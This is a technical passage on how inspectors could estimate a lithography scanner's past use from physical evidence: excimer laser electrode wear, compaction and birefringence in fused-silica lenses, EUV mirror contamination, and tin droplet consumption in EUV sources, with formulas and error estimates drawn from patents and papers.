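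Copies of the pulse count may exist elsewhere. In Gigaphoton's system, each laser sends its pulse count, voltage and gas pressure over the factory's network to a central computer. That computer belongs to the factory, but the supplier may have its own figures. In an announcement in EE Journal (2015), Cymer promised that costs under its service programme would "scale directly with wafer production", which suggests that it has some measure of its customers' output. A state would find it harder to alter a foreign supplier's accounts than those of its own factory.

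If all the records are in doubt, only the chamber's physical condition is left as evidence. Engineers can estimate a chamber's age from its condition, but their methods depend on the pulse counter. The 2023 Gigaphoton application trains a neural network to place a chamber on a ten-step scale of deterioration, using data such as voltage and gas pressure. The pulse count partly determines which step each training example is assigned. To predict a chamber's total life, the software also multiplies its current count, by 10/7 for a chamber at step seven, so a false count would produce a false prediction. The scale is also coarse, since each step covers a tenth of the chamber's life. For the Gigaphoton chambers of 2018, one step is 6 or 7 billion pulses.

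Another application, *Performance estimation method, and training method* (2025), is closer to what an inspector would need. It uses a neural network to estimate voltage or gas pressure from a laser's past data and the number of pulses on its parts. An inspector could enter the declared number of pulses and compare the predicted voltage with the measured voltage. The network would still need past data that the operator had not altered.

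### Dating a chamber by its electrodes

Once technicians have removed a chamber, a laboratory can open it and measure how much metal the electrodes have lost. The most useful published evidence on what that loss means is in *Laser apparatus and method of controlling laser apparatus* (2017), a Gigaphoton patent. Its inventors plotted electrode wear against the total electrical energy that the electrodes had received, and found the two approximately proportional. The energy of a single pulse is

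E = k × C × V² / 2,

where V is the charging voltage, C is the capacitance of the first capacitor and k allows for losses in the circuit. The wear R after N pulses is then

R = α × (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N),

where α depends on the electrode material and has to come from tests. In the patent's example, the electrodes reach the end of their life after 190 billion joules. At the 2.5 joules per discharge that Morton and colleagues give for an older laser, this would take 76 billion pulses, which is reassuringly close to Gigaphoton's ratings.

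To find N, an inspector would divide the measured wear by α and by the average energy of a pulse. Because the energy depends on the square of the voltage, a 5 percent error in the typical voltage produces an error of about 10 percent in the number of pulses. That alone is twice the standard error of the plutonium estimate at Trawsfynydd. The voltage rises as the chamber ages, and its history is in the laser's logs, which the inspector has no particular reason to trust. The inventors proposed adding up energy because they considered the pulse count a poor predictor of electrode life. Scanners had begun to need pulses from 10 to 20 millijoules, and a higher input energy wears the electrodes faster.

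Some lasers avoid part of this problem. Rokitski and colleagues describe one that switches between 90 and 120 watts by dimming the light inside the amplifier, and both its chambers work under the same conditions at either setting. The electrodes in such a laser should be a better record of the number of pulses but a worse record of how much light reached the scanner.

Values for α are scarce, and the best-known estimate of electrode loss is inconsistent. Morton and colleagues state that the anode loses about 3 grams per billion pulses and that its surface drops by about half a millimetre in 10 billion pulses. But the 30 grams of brass lost over 10 billion pulses would have a volume of about 3.5 cubic centimetres. Spread over their discharge surface of 1,500 square millimetres, it would make a layer about 2.4 millimetres thick, nearly five times the depth they give. Some of the metal may have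 come from outside that area, but the discrepancy is too large for either number to serve as a calibration.

The erosion rate also depends on how the manufacturer made and prepared the electrodes. Morton and colleagues ran some electrodes in gas without fluorine before testing them for the equivalent of 10 billion pulses. These eroded about half as much as electrodes with the usual preparation, so an inspector who didn't know about the treatment would estimate about half the true number of pulses. Copper containing fine particles of aluminium oxide also eroded substantially more slowly than brass. Chambers at that time lasted 5 to 10 billion pulses. If a chamber rated at 60 or 70 billion fails after losing a similar amount of metal, its electrodes must erode at roughly a tenth of the old rate.

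Slower erosion also makes the wear harder to measure accurately. If the old rate was half a millimetre in 10 billion pulses, a tenth of that is 5 micrometres per billion. A laboratory can measure that, but the fluoride crust that Guo and colleagues found is as thick as the metal lost in two or three billion pulses at this rate. The laboratory would have to remove the crust without removing metal, then average over an unevenly worn surface.

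Independent research has not yet filled this gap. Guo and colleagues write that earlier results rest mostly on engineering practice, with few quantitative experiments, and that specialists disagree even on whether zinc in the electrodes speeds up or slows corrosion. Their study describes the corroded surfaces in detail, but it covers only one set of operating conditions and does not report how much metal is lost per pulse.

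A cooperative manufacturer could do much better by collecting worn chambers with trustworthy counts from many factories and working out α for each model and how much it varies between chambers. That variation would determine how accurately wear can date a chamber. Neither company appears to have published it, and it may be large. According to the 2023 Gigaphoton application, individual differences between parts of the same type make them reach the end of their lives at different pulse counts, although erosion is not the only possible reason.

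### The chamber against the six tests

Compared with reactor graphite, the chamber's greatest weakness as evidence is that it can be replaced. Technicians can exchange one in 3 to 10 hours, and at a high-volume factory its wear covers perhaps a year of production. Some of that wear may also have occurred in a different laser from the one being inspected. Gigaphoton's 2017 patent allows for electrodes previously used in another machine by having the controller start from the energy they received there.

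Chamber wear is a better cumulative record, since lost electrode metal does not grow back. An inspector would have to measure the remaining metal rather than the gap between the electrodes, because Cymer has patented electrodes that can move forward to close the gap as they wear. Establishing the electrodes' original dimensions is not a serious problem either, provided that the manufacturer shares its drawings. Morton and colleagues describe running each new or rebuilt chamber for about 500 million pulses before use, but that is only about 1 percent of a modern chamber's life.

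Other causes of wear are harder to exclude. Guo and colleagues explain that fluorine keeps reacting with the electrodes while a laser is idle, and that the discharge destroys some of the resulting layer when the laser restarts. Some pulses also expose no wafers, such as those used for adjustment after a complete refill. An operator accused of under-reporting could blame the extra wear on idle time or on these pulses. α also varies with the material, the preparation and perhaps the individual chamber. Even with a perfect pulse count, the inspector would still have to find out how many pulses the factory used for each wafer.

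A used chamber could still serve as a rough check on its own counter. Suppose the counter shows 20 billion pulses, but the electrodes have lost as much metal as electrodes of the same model and preparation lose in 60 billion. Idle time and adjustment pulses would be a very weak explanation for a threefold difference. If the counter showed 55 billion instead, the inspector would have no grounds for an accusation.

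## Radiation damage in lenses and mirrors that stay in the scanner

A busy factory replaces its laser chambers about once a year, but the lens that projects the pattern should last as long as the scanner. *Testing of Optical Materials for 193-nm Applications* (Liberman, Rothschild and colleagues, 1998) gives ten years as the usual target, because periodic replacement would make a scanner far more expensive to run. *Assessing Damage for UV-Laser-Resistant Fused Silica* (Moll, 2002) puts the same lifetime at 100 to 400 billion pulses. At the roughly 48 billion pulses a year that Cymer reported in 2017, a scanner would reach 400 billion in a little over eight years. The light slowly changes the structure of the glass, as neutrons change a reactor's graphite.

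A typical projection lens has 20 to 30 elements, according to Takahashi and Hashiguchi's *Investigation of Compaction and Rarefaction of Fused Silica with ArF Laser Exposure*. Most are fused silica, a very pure silicon dioxide glass. The others are calcium fluoride crystals, which help bring slightly different wavelengths to the same focus.

### How ultraviolet light compacts glass

Ultraviolet light breaks some of the bonds in fused silica's irregular network of atoms, and when new bonds form, the atoms sit slightly closer together. This compaction raises the refractive index, so light takes longer to cross the glass. The surface also sinks a little, which offsets part of the delay. Oldham and Schenker (1997), in *193-nm lithographic system lifetimes as limited by UV compaction*, calculate that compaction of one part per million in an element one centimetre thick delays the light by the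 equivalent of 2.6 nanometres of extra path. They consider a lens worn out when such delays have distorted the light wave by 0.05 wavelengths, or about 10 nanometres.

It takes two photons of 193-nanometre light, absorbed together, to start this process, because each carries 6.4 electronvolts and freeing an electron in fused silica takes about 8.3. The rate of these double absorptions rises with the square of the light's intensity. A pulse with energy density I and length τ has an average intensity of I/τ, so the number of double absorptions in each pulse is proportional to (I/τ)² × τ, or I²/τ. After N pulses, the total is proportional to N × I²/τ.

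Compaction is fast at first and then slows down, so the change in density ρ follows a power of this quantity:

Δρ/ρ = k × (N × I²/τ)^b.

Here N is in millions of pulses, I in millijoules per square centimetre and τ in nanoseconds. Oldham and Schenker found that b was about 0.7 and that a typical k was 0.2 parts per million. Ten million pulses of one millijoule per square centimetre, each lasting 10 nanoseconds, would compact the glass by 0.2 parts per million. They exposed one Corning glass at five energy densities from 1 to 28 millijoules per square centimetre, and all the measurements fell on a single curve, which is good evidence for the squared I in the formula.

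The values of b and k are less settled. *Compaction of fused silica under low-fluence/long-term 193-nm irradiation* (1997) reports an exponent of 0.53 over hundreds of millions of weaker pulses, and Liberman and colleagues cite earlier values from 0.5 to 0.85. An exponent of 0.6 is a reasonable compromise for estimating errors.

Liberman and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory found that fused silica samples given the same dose, equivalent to ten years in a scanner, differed almost tenfold in compaction. They interleaved two lasers to get 800 pulses a second and split the light into 12 beams, each passing through three sample stations. More than 100 samples of fused silica and calcium fluoride received between 1 and 5 billion pulses each. Each fused silica sample followed the power law, but with its own k and b. The two examples they give have exponents of 0.43 and 0.55.

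### From a density change back to pulses

An inspector would need to run the law in reverse:

N = (τ/I²) × [(Δρ/ρ)/k]^(1/b).

With b at 0.6, the bracket is raised to the power 1.67, so a 10 percent error in either the measured density change or k produces an error of about 17 percent in N. A 10 percent error in I produces an error of about 20 percent. If all three errors are independent, the combined error is about 31 percent, six times the standard error of the plutonium estimate at Trawsfynydd.

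If the inspector did not know which glass the lens contained, the tenfold spread found at Lincoln Laboratory would produce a 46-fold spread in N. Knowing the general grade would help, but not enough. The high-quality ultraviolet glasses that Oldham and Schenker tested varied by up to 25 percent around their average, so the estimate of N could still be anywhere from 38 percent too low to 45 percent too high. The best remedy would be for a laboratory to expose an unused piece of the same block of glass to a known number of pulses.

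*At-wavelength characterization of DUV-radiation-induced damage in fused silica* (Lee, Piao and colleagues, 2000) provides data for a small check of that idea. The researchers exposed two samples of the same type of glass to the same laser beam, one for seven hours and the other for five hours at slightly higher power. At 330 pulses a second, that is 8.3 million and 5.9 million pulses. They inferred index changes of 1.4 and 1.2 parts per million from the stress in the glass. With the second sample as the calibration and b set to 0.6, the formula gives the correct count of 8.3 million pulses for the first. The exact match is partly luck, since rounding in the published figures could move the answer by up to 13 percent. Their direct measurements of the delay in the light give 7.9 million, about 5 percent too low.

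This was an easy case, because the calibration sample was almost identical and had received a similar dose. The two measuring methods also gave sizes for the change that differed by 15 percent in one sample and 18 percent in the other. An inspector who calibrated with one method and measured with the other would get a pulse count wrong by about 26 to 32 percent.

Compaction lasts unless someone heats the glass. Lee and colleagues reversed about 28 percent of the compaction in 35 minutes at 200°C and nearly all of it in an hour at 600°C, although a slight dent seems to have remained in the surface. An operator could hardly do this to an assembled and precisely aligned lens.

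### Expansion in weak light

Most of these compaction experiments used stronger pulses than a projection lens receives, which are typically 0.1 millijoules per square centimetre or less, according to Moll. Van Peski-Oosterbaan, Morton and Bor (2000), in *Behavior of fused silica irradiated by low level 193 nm excimer laser*, exposed glass from seven suppliers to up to 40 billion pulses of 0.1 millijoules per square centimetre. After tens of billions of pulses, light crossed the exposed areas faster than before, the opposite of compaction's effect. When they exposed two of the samples to 100 million much stronger pulses, the light slowed down, as the compaction law predicts.

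Moll, a scientist at the glassmaker Corning, attributes the difference to hydrogen dissolved in the glass. Under ultraviolet light, the hydrogen helps to form hydroxyl groups, which make the glass expand. These groups also raise the refractive index directly, rather than through a change in density. Compaction, expansion and the direct rise in refractive index occur at once, and each depends differently on the number and strength of the pulses.

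The combination can make a wavefront measurement ambiguous. A wavefront is a surface along which the light wave is in step, and a delay in part of the lens dents it. *Lifetime Modeling of Laser-Induced Density and Refractive Index Changes in Fused Silica* (Moll, 2003) presents a model in which the wavefront in the exposed area first moves ahead, then returns to its original position and finally falls behind as pulses accumulate. A well-used piece of glass could therefore give the same reading as a new one. The result can also depend on the colour of the measuring light. In one of Moll's samples, the optical path was shorter when measured with a 633-nanometre laser but longer with a 193-nanometre laser. An inspector could separate the effects by also measuring stress in the glass, which depends only on the changes in density.

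Takahashi and Hashiguchi, engineers at Canon, came closest to real operating conditions. They exposed three glasses to as many as 40 billion pulses of 0.026 to 0.276 millijoules per square centimetre, and measured them every 2.5 billion pulses. The refractive index rose in one glass, fell in another, and stayed roughly constant in the third because the two effects nearly cancelled. In their fitted formula, the term that lowers the index is proportional to N × I, and the term that raises it depends on N × I²/τ, where N is the number of pulses, I is the energy density per pulse, and τ is the pulse duration.

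N × I is the more useful quantity for an inspector. It is the total light energy that has crossed each square centimetre, the counterpart of neutron fluence in a reactor. It stays the same whether a factory delivers a wafer's dose in many weak pulses or fewer strong ones. Compaction instead depends on N × I²/τ, which would double for the same number of wafers if the factory used half as many pulses at twice the energy. Expansion could therefore be the better record, if an inspector could separate it from compaction.

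Calibrating either effect over a lens's full life would be slow. At the 4,000 pulses a second that the Canon engineers used, 40 billion pulses take about 116 days and 400 billion take more than three years. Mühlig and Bublitz (2014), in *Accelerated lifetime testing of fused silica for deep ultraviolet laser applications revised*, sped up ageing by cooling samples with liquid nitrogen, then measured how much light the samples absorbed. The speed-up differed strongly between types of glass, so this method would itself need calibrating.

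### Birefringence, and the crystal that ages well

A compacted area stresses the glass around it, and stress makes glass birefringent, meaning that light polarised in one direction travels faster than light polarised at right angles to it. Oldham and Schenker used this effect to detect compaction of a few parts per billion. Ordinary interferometry, which compares the light with a reference beam, could detect it only at hundreds of parts per billion.

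Immersion scanners need controlled polarisation, preferably linear, and linearly polarised light causes a second kind of birefringence in the middle of the exposed area. According to *Synthetic silica having low polarization-induced birefringence*, a Corning patent application (Allan, Bookbinder and colleagues, 2010), this birefringence is approximately proportional to the total light the glass has received, until it saturates. The constant of proportionality depends on the glass. In theory, this is the best record in the lens, because a 10 percent error in the measurement would cause only a 10 percent error in the total light.

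But the signal is very small, because glassmakers have worked to reduce it. For one of the preferred glasses in the application, a is at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, with N in millions and I in microjoules per square centimetre. Five billion pulses of 40 microjoules per square centimetre would produce at most 0.1 nanometres of birefringence per centimetre of glass. Even the best new glass may start with nearly that much, so the inspector would need a measurement from before the lens went into service. Light without linear polarisation leaves almost no birefringence in the centre, so the reading would also depend on how often the factory had used each polarisation setting.

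Calcium fluoride shows much less evidence of use. Oldham and Schenker expected crystals like it not to compact, and Liberman and colleagues found that it resists damage better than fused silica and that impurities cause most of its loss of transparency. However, *Measurement of excimer-laser-induced birefringence in fused silica and calcium fluoride* (2000) reports induced birefringence in both materials. Oldham and Schenker suggested using calcium fluoride for the elements nearest the wafer, where the light is most intense, which would remove the glass most likely to show heavy use.

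### Reading a lens without taking it apart

A laboratory normally has to remove an element from the lens to map its stress. The wavefront of an assembled lens is easier to measure, and *Phase-shifting point-diffraction interferometry at 193 nm* (Lee, Naulleau and colleagues, 2000) reports such a measurement for a complete imaging system. However, this measurement gives only the combined effect of all the elements, which may be made of different glasses and have received different amounts of light, so expansion in one element could cancel compaction in another.

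The combined effect may also be tiny. Takahashi and Hashiguchi estimated how much a lens's wavefront would change over seven years, or about 50 billion pulses. With their most stable glass, the change was less than 0.005 wavelengths, or about one nanometre. To achieve 10 percent accuracy, an inspector would have to measure this change to within a tenth of a nanometre, and would need an equally good measurement of the lens when it was new. Their other two glasses changed more, so they recommended against relying on them.

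Adjustments to the lens would complicate the comparison. Oldham and Schenker left simple focus errors out of their lifetime calculation because operators can correct them directly. A repeatedly adjusted lens could have a good wavefront despite considerable damage, so the inspector would also need the adjustment settings.

Transmission is simpler to measure, because it only requires comparing the light that enters the lens with the light that leaves it. Ultraviolet light creates defects in fused silica, called colour centres, that absorb some of the light. Liberman and colleagues calculate that a lens with half a metre of glass would lose 20 percent of its light at an absorption coefficient of 0.002 per centimetre, which many of their samples exceeded. That is a much larger signal than a nanometre of wavefront error, but absorption follows the pulse count less closely. It often fell during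 the first 100 million pulses, perhaps because the laser was cleaning the surface, then levelled off in some samples and kept growing in others. After similar exposure, the added absorption differed by up to 40 times between grades of fused silica. Moll expects absorption in a projection lens to level off after tens to hundreds of billions of pulses, after which it could not be used to estimate further production.

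Technicians might also have replaced some elements. When Oldham and Schenker wrote, some engineers were already suggesting that manufacturers make the last few elements easy to replace, since the intense light near the wafer damages them fastest. Oldham and Schenker doubted that this would extend a lens's life very much. In their model, about half of the total error could come from elements deep inside the lens, near the pupil, where light from all parts of the mask overlaps. Those elements would still carry damage from earlier use after such a repair, but the wavefront of the whole lens would show much less wear.

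### Masks and illumination settings

Even a perfect record of damage would fit more than one pulse count, because the damage also depends on what the factory printed. For each layer, engineers choose how widely the light spreads through the lens. Oldham and Schenker calculated how long their model lens would last under constant use at 1,000 pulses a second. It reached the same error limit after four months (about 10 billion pulses) with a narrow illumination setting and after ten months (about 26 billion pulses) with a wider one.

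The mask also affects how long the lens lasts, because its dark areas block light. In the same model, the lens's life is inversely proportional to the square of the mask's transmission. With a mask that passes 35 percent of the light, the lens would take four times as many pulses to reach the same error as with a mask that passes 70 percent. Both masks need the same number of pulses per wafer, because the bright parts of the pattern require the same dose. An inspector who assumed the wrong mask could therefore get the number of wafers wrong by a factor of four.

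The lenses that light the mask would avoid this problem, because light reaches them before any pattern blocks it. Most of them are also fused silica, so they might be better to examine than the projection lens if the factory has not replaced them. The illumination setting would still affect where the light falls on them.

If a scanner had always printed the same layer, an inspector could calibrate for that layer's mask and setting. But a scanner may print many different layers over ten years, and the average intensity is not enough to correct for compaction, which depends on the square of the intensity. If half the pulses through an element were twice as intense as the other half, an inspector who used the average would overestimate the number of pulses by 11 percent.

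A detailed map of the uneven damage in a lens could perhaps show which illumination settings the factory had used most, and so hint at whether it had made memory or logic chips. Takahashi and Hashiguchi found that among logic layers, gate layers, which form the switching parts of transistors, changed the lens most. In memory chips, gate and local metal layers changed it most. Some of these layers use dipole illumination, in which light comes from two separate patches and should therefore age two separate areas of some lens elements. There appears to be no published test of using lens maps this way, and they would not distinguish an AI processor from another logic chip with similar layers.

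### Carbon and oxygen on EUV mirrors

EUV mirrors wear mainly at the surface. Hill, Ermanoski and colleagues (2006), in *EUV testing of multilayer mirrors*, describe a coating of at least 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair about 7 nanometres thick, that reflects nearly 70 percent of the light. The industry wanted these mirrors to last 30,000 hours with a loss of no more than a few percent. The illumination mirrors should age fastest, other things being equal. At 67 percent per reflection, the first of ten mirrors receives about 37 times as much light as the last. (Tin from the plasma is mostly a problem for the collector.)

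Even in a vacuum, traces of oil and other hydrocarbons settle on the mirrors. EUV light and the electrons it knocks loose break these molecules apart and leave a film of carbon. According to *EUV optics lifetime* (van Kampen, 2016), a presentation from ASML's research department, this film could record light if hydrocarbons are plentiful and the light is weak, because it then grows in proportion to the light's intensity. If hydrocarbons are scarce and the light is strong, the film grows only as fast as new molecules arrive. In a clean, bright scanner, its thickness would therefore reveal more about the vacuum than about the number of wafers.

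Water damages mirrors by oxidation. The light splits water molecules on the mirror, and the oxygen attacks its protective cap, often a thin layer of ruthenium, and eventually the layers below. Oxygen also removes carbon, so oxidation and carbon buildup counteract each other. Hill and colleagues found that a trace of methanol vapour, at 2 to 4 percent of the water pressure, completely prevented the damage that water caused in ten-hour exposures. In exposures of 40 hours or more, the mirror lost less reflectivity at the centre of the beam, where the dose was highest, than in the area around it, so reflectivity does not have to fall steadily with dose. They warn that a small test spot may behave differently from a fully lit mirror.

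Scanner makers have also learned to reverse most of this damage. Moors, Spee and colleagues estimated in *Progress in EUV optics lifetime expectations* that without countermeasures the optics would last only a few hours. As van Kampen describes, the solution is to run the scanner with a little hydrogen gas inside. EUV light splits the hydrogen into reactive atoms and ions, which turn carbon into methane and pull oxygen out of the oxidised cap. In one experiment this removed a carbon spot about 4 nanometres thick. Oxidised ruthenium caps recovered completely, apart from some residue where oxidation had gone deep. Because the light that causes the damage also drives the cleaning, a heavily used mirror may be no dirtier than a lightly used one.

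The permanent loss of reflectivity that remains would be hard to measure accurately. The reflectometer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Hill worked, had an uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points. If a mirror had lost 2 percentage points of reflectivity over its life, that uncertainty would be 15 percent of the loss, even before converting the loss into a number of pulses. Using a reflectometer also requires removing the mirror. Measuring the light passing through the whole scanner would avoid that, but would again combine the losses from all the mirrors in one number.

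### The glass under the mirror coating

EUV light that gets through a mirror's reflective coating can compact the thick block of glass or glass-ceramic beneath it. Hydrogen in the scanner cannot clean this damage away, so it looks more like the damage in reactor graphite. According to *Reflective Optical Element for the EUV Wavelength Range* (Weiss, Kerwien and colleagues, 2014), a patent application from the optics maker Carl Zeiss SMT, long exposure can shrink the affected glass by a few percent. That is thousands of times the compaction in a DUV lens, though the compaction occurs only in the top 5 micrometres.

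Because such shrinkage would distort the mirror, Zeiss has looked for ways to prevent it. Weiss and colleagues propose a protective layer that lets less than 10 percent of the EUV light, and ideally less than 2 percent, reach the glass. Compaction eventually saturates, so Clauss and Weiser (2012), in *Substrates and mirrors for EUV microlithography, and methods for producing them*, bombard the glass with electrons or ions during manufacture until it has little left to shrink. A mirror treated this way would shrink little more in the scanner, so its shrinkage would be weak evidence of how many wafers the scanner had printed.

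Kaes, Bezold and colleagues (2021), in *Method for producing a reflecting optical element of a projection exposure apparatus*, another Zeiss application, also report that compacted mirror glass slowly expands again, probably as its defects relax. They propose heating new mirrors for one to 1,000 hours so that most of this expansion happens before use, and aim to keep later changes in the extra density below 20 percent over seven years. Patent applications do not show which of these treatments Zeiss uses in production. An inspector would need the company to say how it had made each mirror, and even an untreated mirror might have lost part of its record by the time anyone examined it.

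## Tin droplets and the mass of tin an EUV source consumes

Every pulse of EUV light uses up a droplet of tin. If all the droplets weigh the same, an inspector could in principle calculate the number of pulses by dividing the weight of tin a source has consumed by the weight of one droplet, without needing a wear coefficient. The plasma destroys the droplet but not its tin atoms, so all the tin must still exist somewhere. If droplet generators wore out after a predictable amount of use, the number of worn-out generators would be a second record of how much the source had run.

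### From molten tin to EUV light

*EUVL Exposure Tools for HVM* (Fomenkov, 2016), a presentation from ASML, shows how the generator melts tin in a vessel and then uses an inert gas to push the liquid through a filter and out of a nozzle. In one set of tests the nozzle was 5.5 micrometres wide. Mechanical vibrations break the jet into droplets.

The jet first breaks up into about 5 million small droplets a second. As Fomenkov and colleagues describe, these merge in flight, about a hundred at a time, into 50,000 larger droplets a second. Each is about 30 micrometres wide and travels 1.5 millimetres behind the one before. The gap has to be that large because the plasma from one droplet pushes on the next and can distort it. Engineers widen the gap by raising the gas pressure, which makes the droplets fly faster. In ASML's tests, raising the pressure from 3.5 to 55.2 megapascals increased their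 speed from 26 to 121 metres a second.

The main laser beam is much wider than a droplet. *EUV light source and apparatus for EUV lithography* (Cheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020), a TSMC patent application, gives the beam's width at the target as 200 to 300 micrometres, so most of it would miss a 30-micrometre droplet. The weaker first pulse, called the pre-pulse, spreads the droplet into a disc or a thin cloud about as wide as the main beam. Fomenkov and colleagues' sources turned about 1 percent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light without a pre-pulse, while test sources that used one reached 6 percent. A source still needs more than 20 kilowatts of laser power to send 200 watts of EUV light into the scanner.

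### A tenth of a microgram at a time

A droplet of diameter d weighs

m = (π/6) × ρ × d³,

where ρ is the density of liquid tin, about 7 grams per cubic centimetre. For a diameter of 30 micrometres this gives 0.1 micrograms. At 50,000 droplets a second, the source uses 5 milligrams of tin a second, or about 430 grams a day. In a year of continuous running it would use about 156 kilograms, in 1.6 trillion droplets.

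Because the diameter is cubed, a 10 percent error in d produces an error of about 30 percent in the weight. The published sizes differ by more than 10 percent. Fomenkov and colleagues list 20 to 30 micrometres as typical, and a 30-micrometre droplet weighs 3.4 times as much as a 20-micrometre one. With 25-micrometre droplets, daily use would fall to about 250 grams.

An inspector could avoid this problem by weighing the tin that a source releases in an hour, about 18 grams, and dividing by the number of droplets to get their average mass. The droplet count would be very accurate because the spacing between droplets is regular to within a fraction of a percent. The result would apply to the past only if the nozzle, gas pressure and droplet rate had stayed the same.

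The number of droplets made from a given mass of tin depends on the droplet rate. In ASML's tests, one nozzle at almost the same pressure made 37-micrometre droplets at 30,000 a second and 31-micrometre droplets at 50,000 a second. Both settings work out to about 5.5 milligrams of tin a second, because the nozzle and the pressure determine how much tin flows, while the vibration only determines how many droplets it breaks into. A kilogram of tin would therefore make 5.4 billion droplets at the first setting and 9.2 billion at the second. Nozzle wear would increase the flow, which rises roughly with the square of the nozzle's width. A 5.5-micrometre nozzle that widened by half a micrometre would pass about 19 percent more tin.

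### Run times and refills

An inspector might try to get a total for past years by counting used droplet generators or tin refills. Early generators did not last long. A nozzle a few micrometres wide clogs easily, so the tin passes through a filter first. Cheng and colleagues name clogging as a cause of failure. Generators have since become longer-lasting, and Fomenkov and colleagues credit much of the improvement to better materials and cleaner tin.

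According to ASML figures in WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019), a droplet generator lasted about 100 hours in 2014 and more than 1,000 in 2019, after a 30 percent improvement in the last year. Progress was slower in factories than in the laboratory. By mid-2016 a new design had run for over 1,000 hours inside ASML, while one on trial at a customer had passed 350 hours, and both were still working. A 2019 summary by EUV Litho, a company that organises workshops on the technology, gave an expected lifetime of 4,000 hours by 2020. No later figure appears to be public.

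An old generator could thus have run for anywhere from 100 to 4,000 hours, depending on its model. Running times could also vary widely within one model, because a stray particle can block a nozzle after a week or after several months. The filter might be a better record, since it collects particles from all the tin that passes through it. But the amount it collects also depends on how clean the tin was, and nobody appears to have published a figure for converting the amount of particles into the amount of tin.

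Refills used to give a better indication of how long a source had run. At 5 milligrams a second, a source uses 1.8 kilograms of tin in 100 hours and 18 kilograms in 1,000 hours. When a canister ran out, technicians had to shut the source down, refill it and restart it, so each refill marked a fixed amount of running. ASML removed the need for a shutdown with the NXE:3400C, a scanner it began shipping in 2019, which takes on new tin while the source is running. *Laser produced plasma EUV sources for N5 HVM and beyond* (2021) describes an automated tin supply on the same model. Replacing the whole droplet generator still interrupts production. The procedure patented for TSMC in *Refill and replacement method for droplet generator* (Tu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) requires the laser to stop. A factory with an automated supply may well log how much tin it has added, but that log is another of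 the operator's records.

### Droplets that never become light

Even with a reliable total for the tin, the inspector would still have to allow for the source making light only in bursts. The Cymer patent *EUV light source with subsystem(s) for maintaining LPP drive laser output* (Partlo, Sandstrom and colleagues, 2014) describes a typical burst of about 20,000 pulses in half a second. The pause before the next field lasts a fraction of a second, or longer when the scanner changes wafers or takes measurements.

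In the patented design, droplets keep coming during all these pauses. The laser keeps firing too, because its mirrors and lenses would otherwise cool down and change shape, which would spoil the beam. The controller simply shifts the timing so that the laser pulses miss the tin. (A counter on the laser would therefore have the same defect as a tin total.)

A patent does not prove that ASML built its sources this way, but other evidence suggests that it did. Fomenkov and colleagues describe the droplets as a constant stream, and WikiChip Fuse mentions a catcher for droplets that the laser has not hit. Stopping and restarting the jet between fields would probably also disturb its aim, and the droplets have to arrive within about two micrometres of their target. The mass of tin consumed therefore mainly measures how long the droplet generator has been on.

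This can be far from the number of exposures. Fomenkov and colleagues give 60 percent as a typical duty cycle, the share of normal operating time in which the source produces light, so about 40 percent of the tin is wasted even in a busy machine. Over longer periods the share wasted may be much higher. Fomenkov's 2016 presentation equates about three months of work in a factory with 80 billion pulses. In three months at 50,000 a second, a generator releases about 390 billion droplets. If it ran for 80 percent of that time, roughly the availability of the better machines then, it would still release 315 billion, and only a quarter would have become pulses.

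A source that ran continuously for a year would thus use the same 156 kilograms of tin whether it produced about 950 billion pulses, at a 60 percent duty cycle, or about 390 billion, with the laser hitting only a quarter of the droplets. It would also use that much if it stood ready all year and printed nothing.

The amount of tin a source uses sets an upper limit on its pulses, since each pulse needs a droplet. But a factory has good reason to keep such expensive machines ready around the clock, so this limit would usually be close to what an inspector could calculate from the number of listed scanners. Tin would be more useful for detecting a false claim that a scanner had been shut down for a year, because a hundred kilograms of used tin from its source would be hard to explain.

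### Catcher, bucket and exhaust

Used tin collects in several places, which could help distinguish exposures from idle running. In the source Cheng and colleagues describe, droplets the laser misses fly into a heated catcher opposite the generator. Droplets it hits turn into vapour, ions and small debris. Heated, rotating vanes catch much of this material, and the molten tin runs into a bucket.

Some of the tin instead reacts with hydrogen in the vessel to form a gas called stannane, which pumps carry away. Part of the stannane breaks down before it gets out, leaving tin on the vessel's surfaces, including the collector mirror. Fomenkov and colleagues also warn that tin can build up on the walls until it falls or drips off.

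An inspector who weighed all the tin together would be measuring running time. The tin in the bucket is more promising. It comes from droplets that the laser hit, so its weight should rise with the number of pulses. To estimate that number, the inspector would have to know what share of each exploded droplet reaches the bucket. That share probably depends on the gas flow, the temperature of the vanes and the shape of the pre-pulse, and no one appears to have published it for any commercial source.

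*Tin inventory for HVM EUVL sources*, by Richardson, Takenoshita and Schmid, is an early attempt to model where the tin goes. In one case, a source releases 48,000 droplets a second, each 52 micrometres wide, and hits half of them. It would use 4 kilograms of tin a week, of which 9 grams would produce the light. They assumed that half of the tin in each exploded droplet could be recovered, so 3 kilograms would be recoverable and 1 would scatter through the chamber.

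These figures assume that tin flows only during exposures, which take up 9 of every 36 seconds. If the droplets never stopped, the same source would use about 16 kilograms a week, but the scattered tin would still weigh 1 kilogram. This is a good reason to weigh the scattered tin rather than the total. But the 50 percent recovery is an assumption, and any error in it would directly affect the estimated number of pulses.

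An inspector would also depend on the factory to keep the waste tin for weighing, because technicians regularly swap the bucket and clear the catcher. The tin would be easier to hide than the depleted uranium in Fetter's enrichment method because it is less bulky. A year's supply for one machine is 156 kilograms, or about 21 litres, which would fit in a couple of household buckets.

Recycling would make the total even harder to reconstruct. Cheng and colleagues' application is mainly about filtering the tin from the bucket and the catcher and feeding it back to the droplet generator, so the same metal could pass through the source many times. If a factory recovered 90 percent of its tin, it would need to buy only about 16 kilograms a year for each source instead of 156, and no one could tell from its purchases or its waste that each source still used 156. The application does not show whether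 TSMC recycles tin in this way.

### More light from each droplet

The amount of light produced per gram of tin has also changed, because ASML has raised the power of its sources mostly by getting more light out of each droplet. The table below combines published power levels with droplet rates, assuming in every row that the droplets are 30 micrometres in diameter and that the laser hits all of them.

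| Source | EUV power | Droplets per second | Droplets per joule of light | Tin per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In factories, 2016 | 80 W | 50,000 | 625 | 62 micrograms |
| In factories, 2019 | 250 W | 50,000 | 200 | 20 micrograms |
| Strongest commercial source, 2026 | 600 W | 60,000 | 100 | 10 micrograms |
| Laboratory demonstration | 1,000 W | 100,000 | 100 | 10 micrograms |

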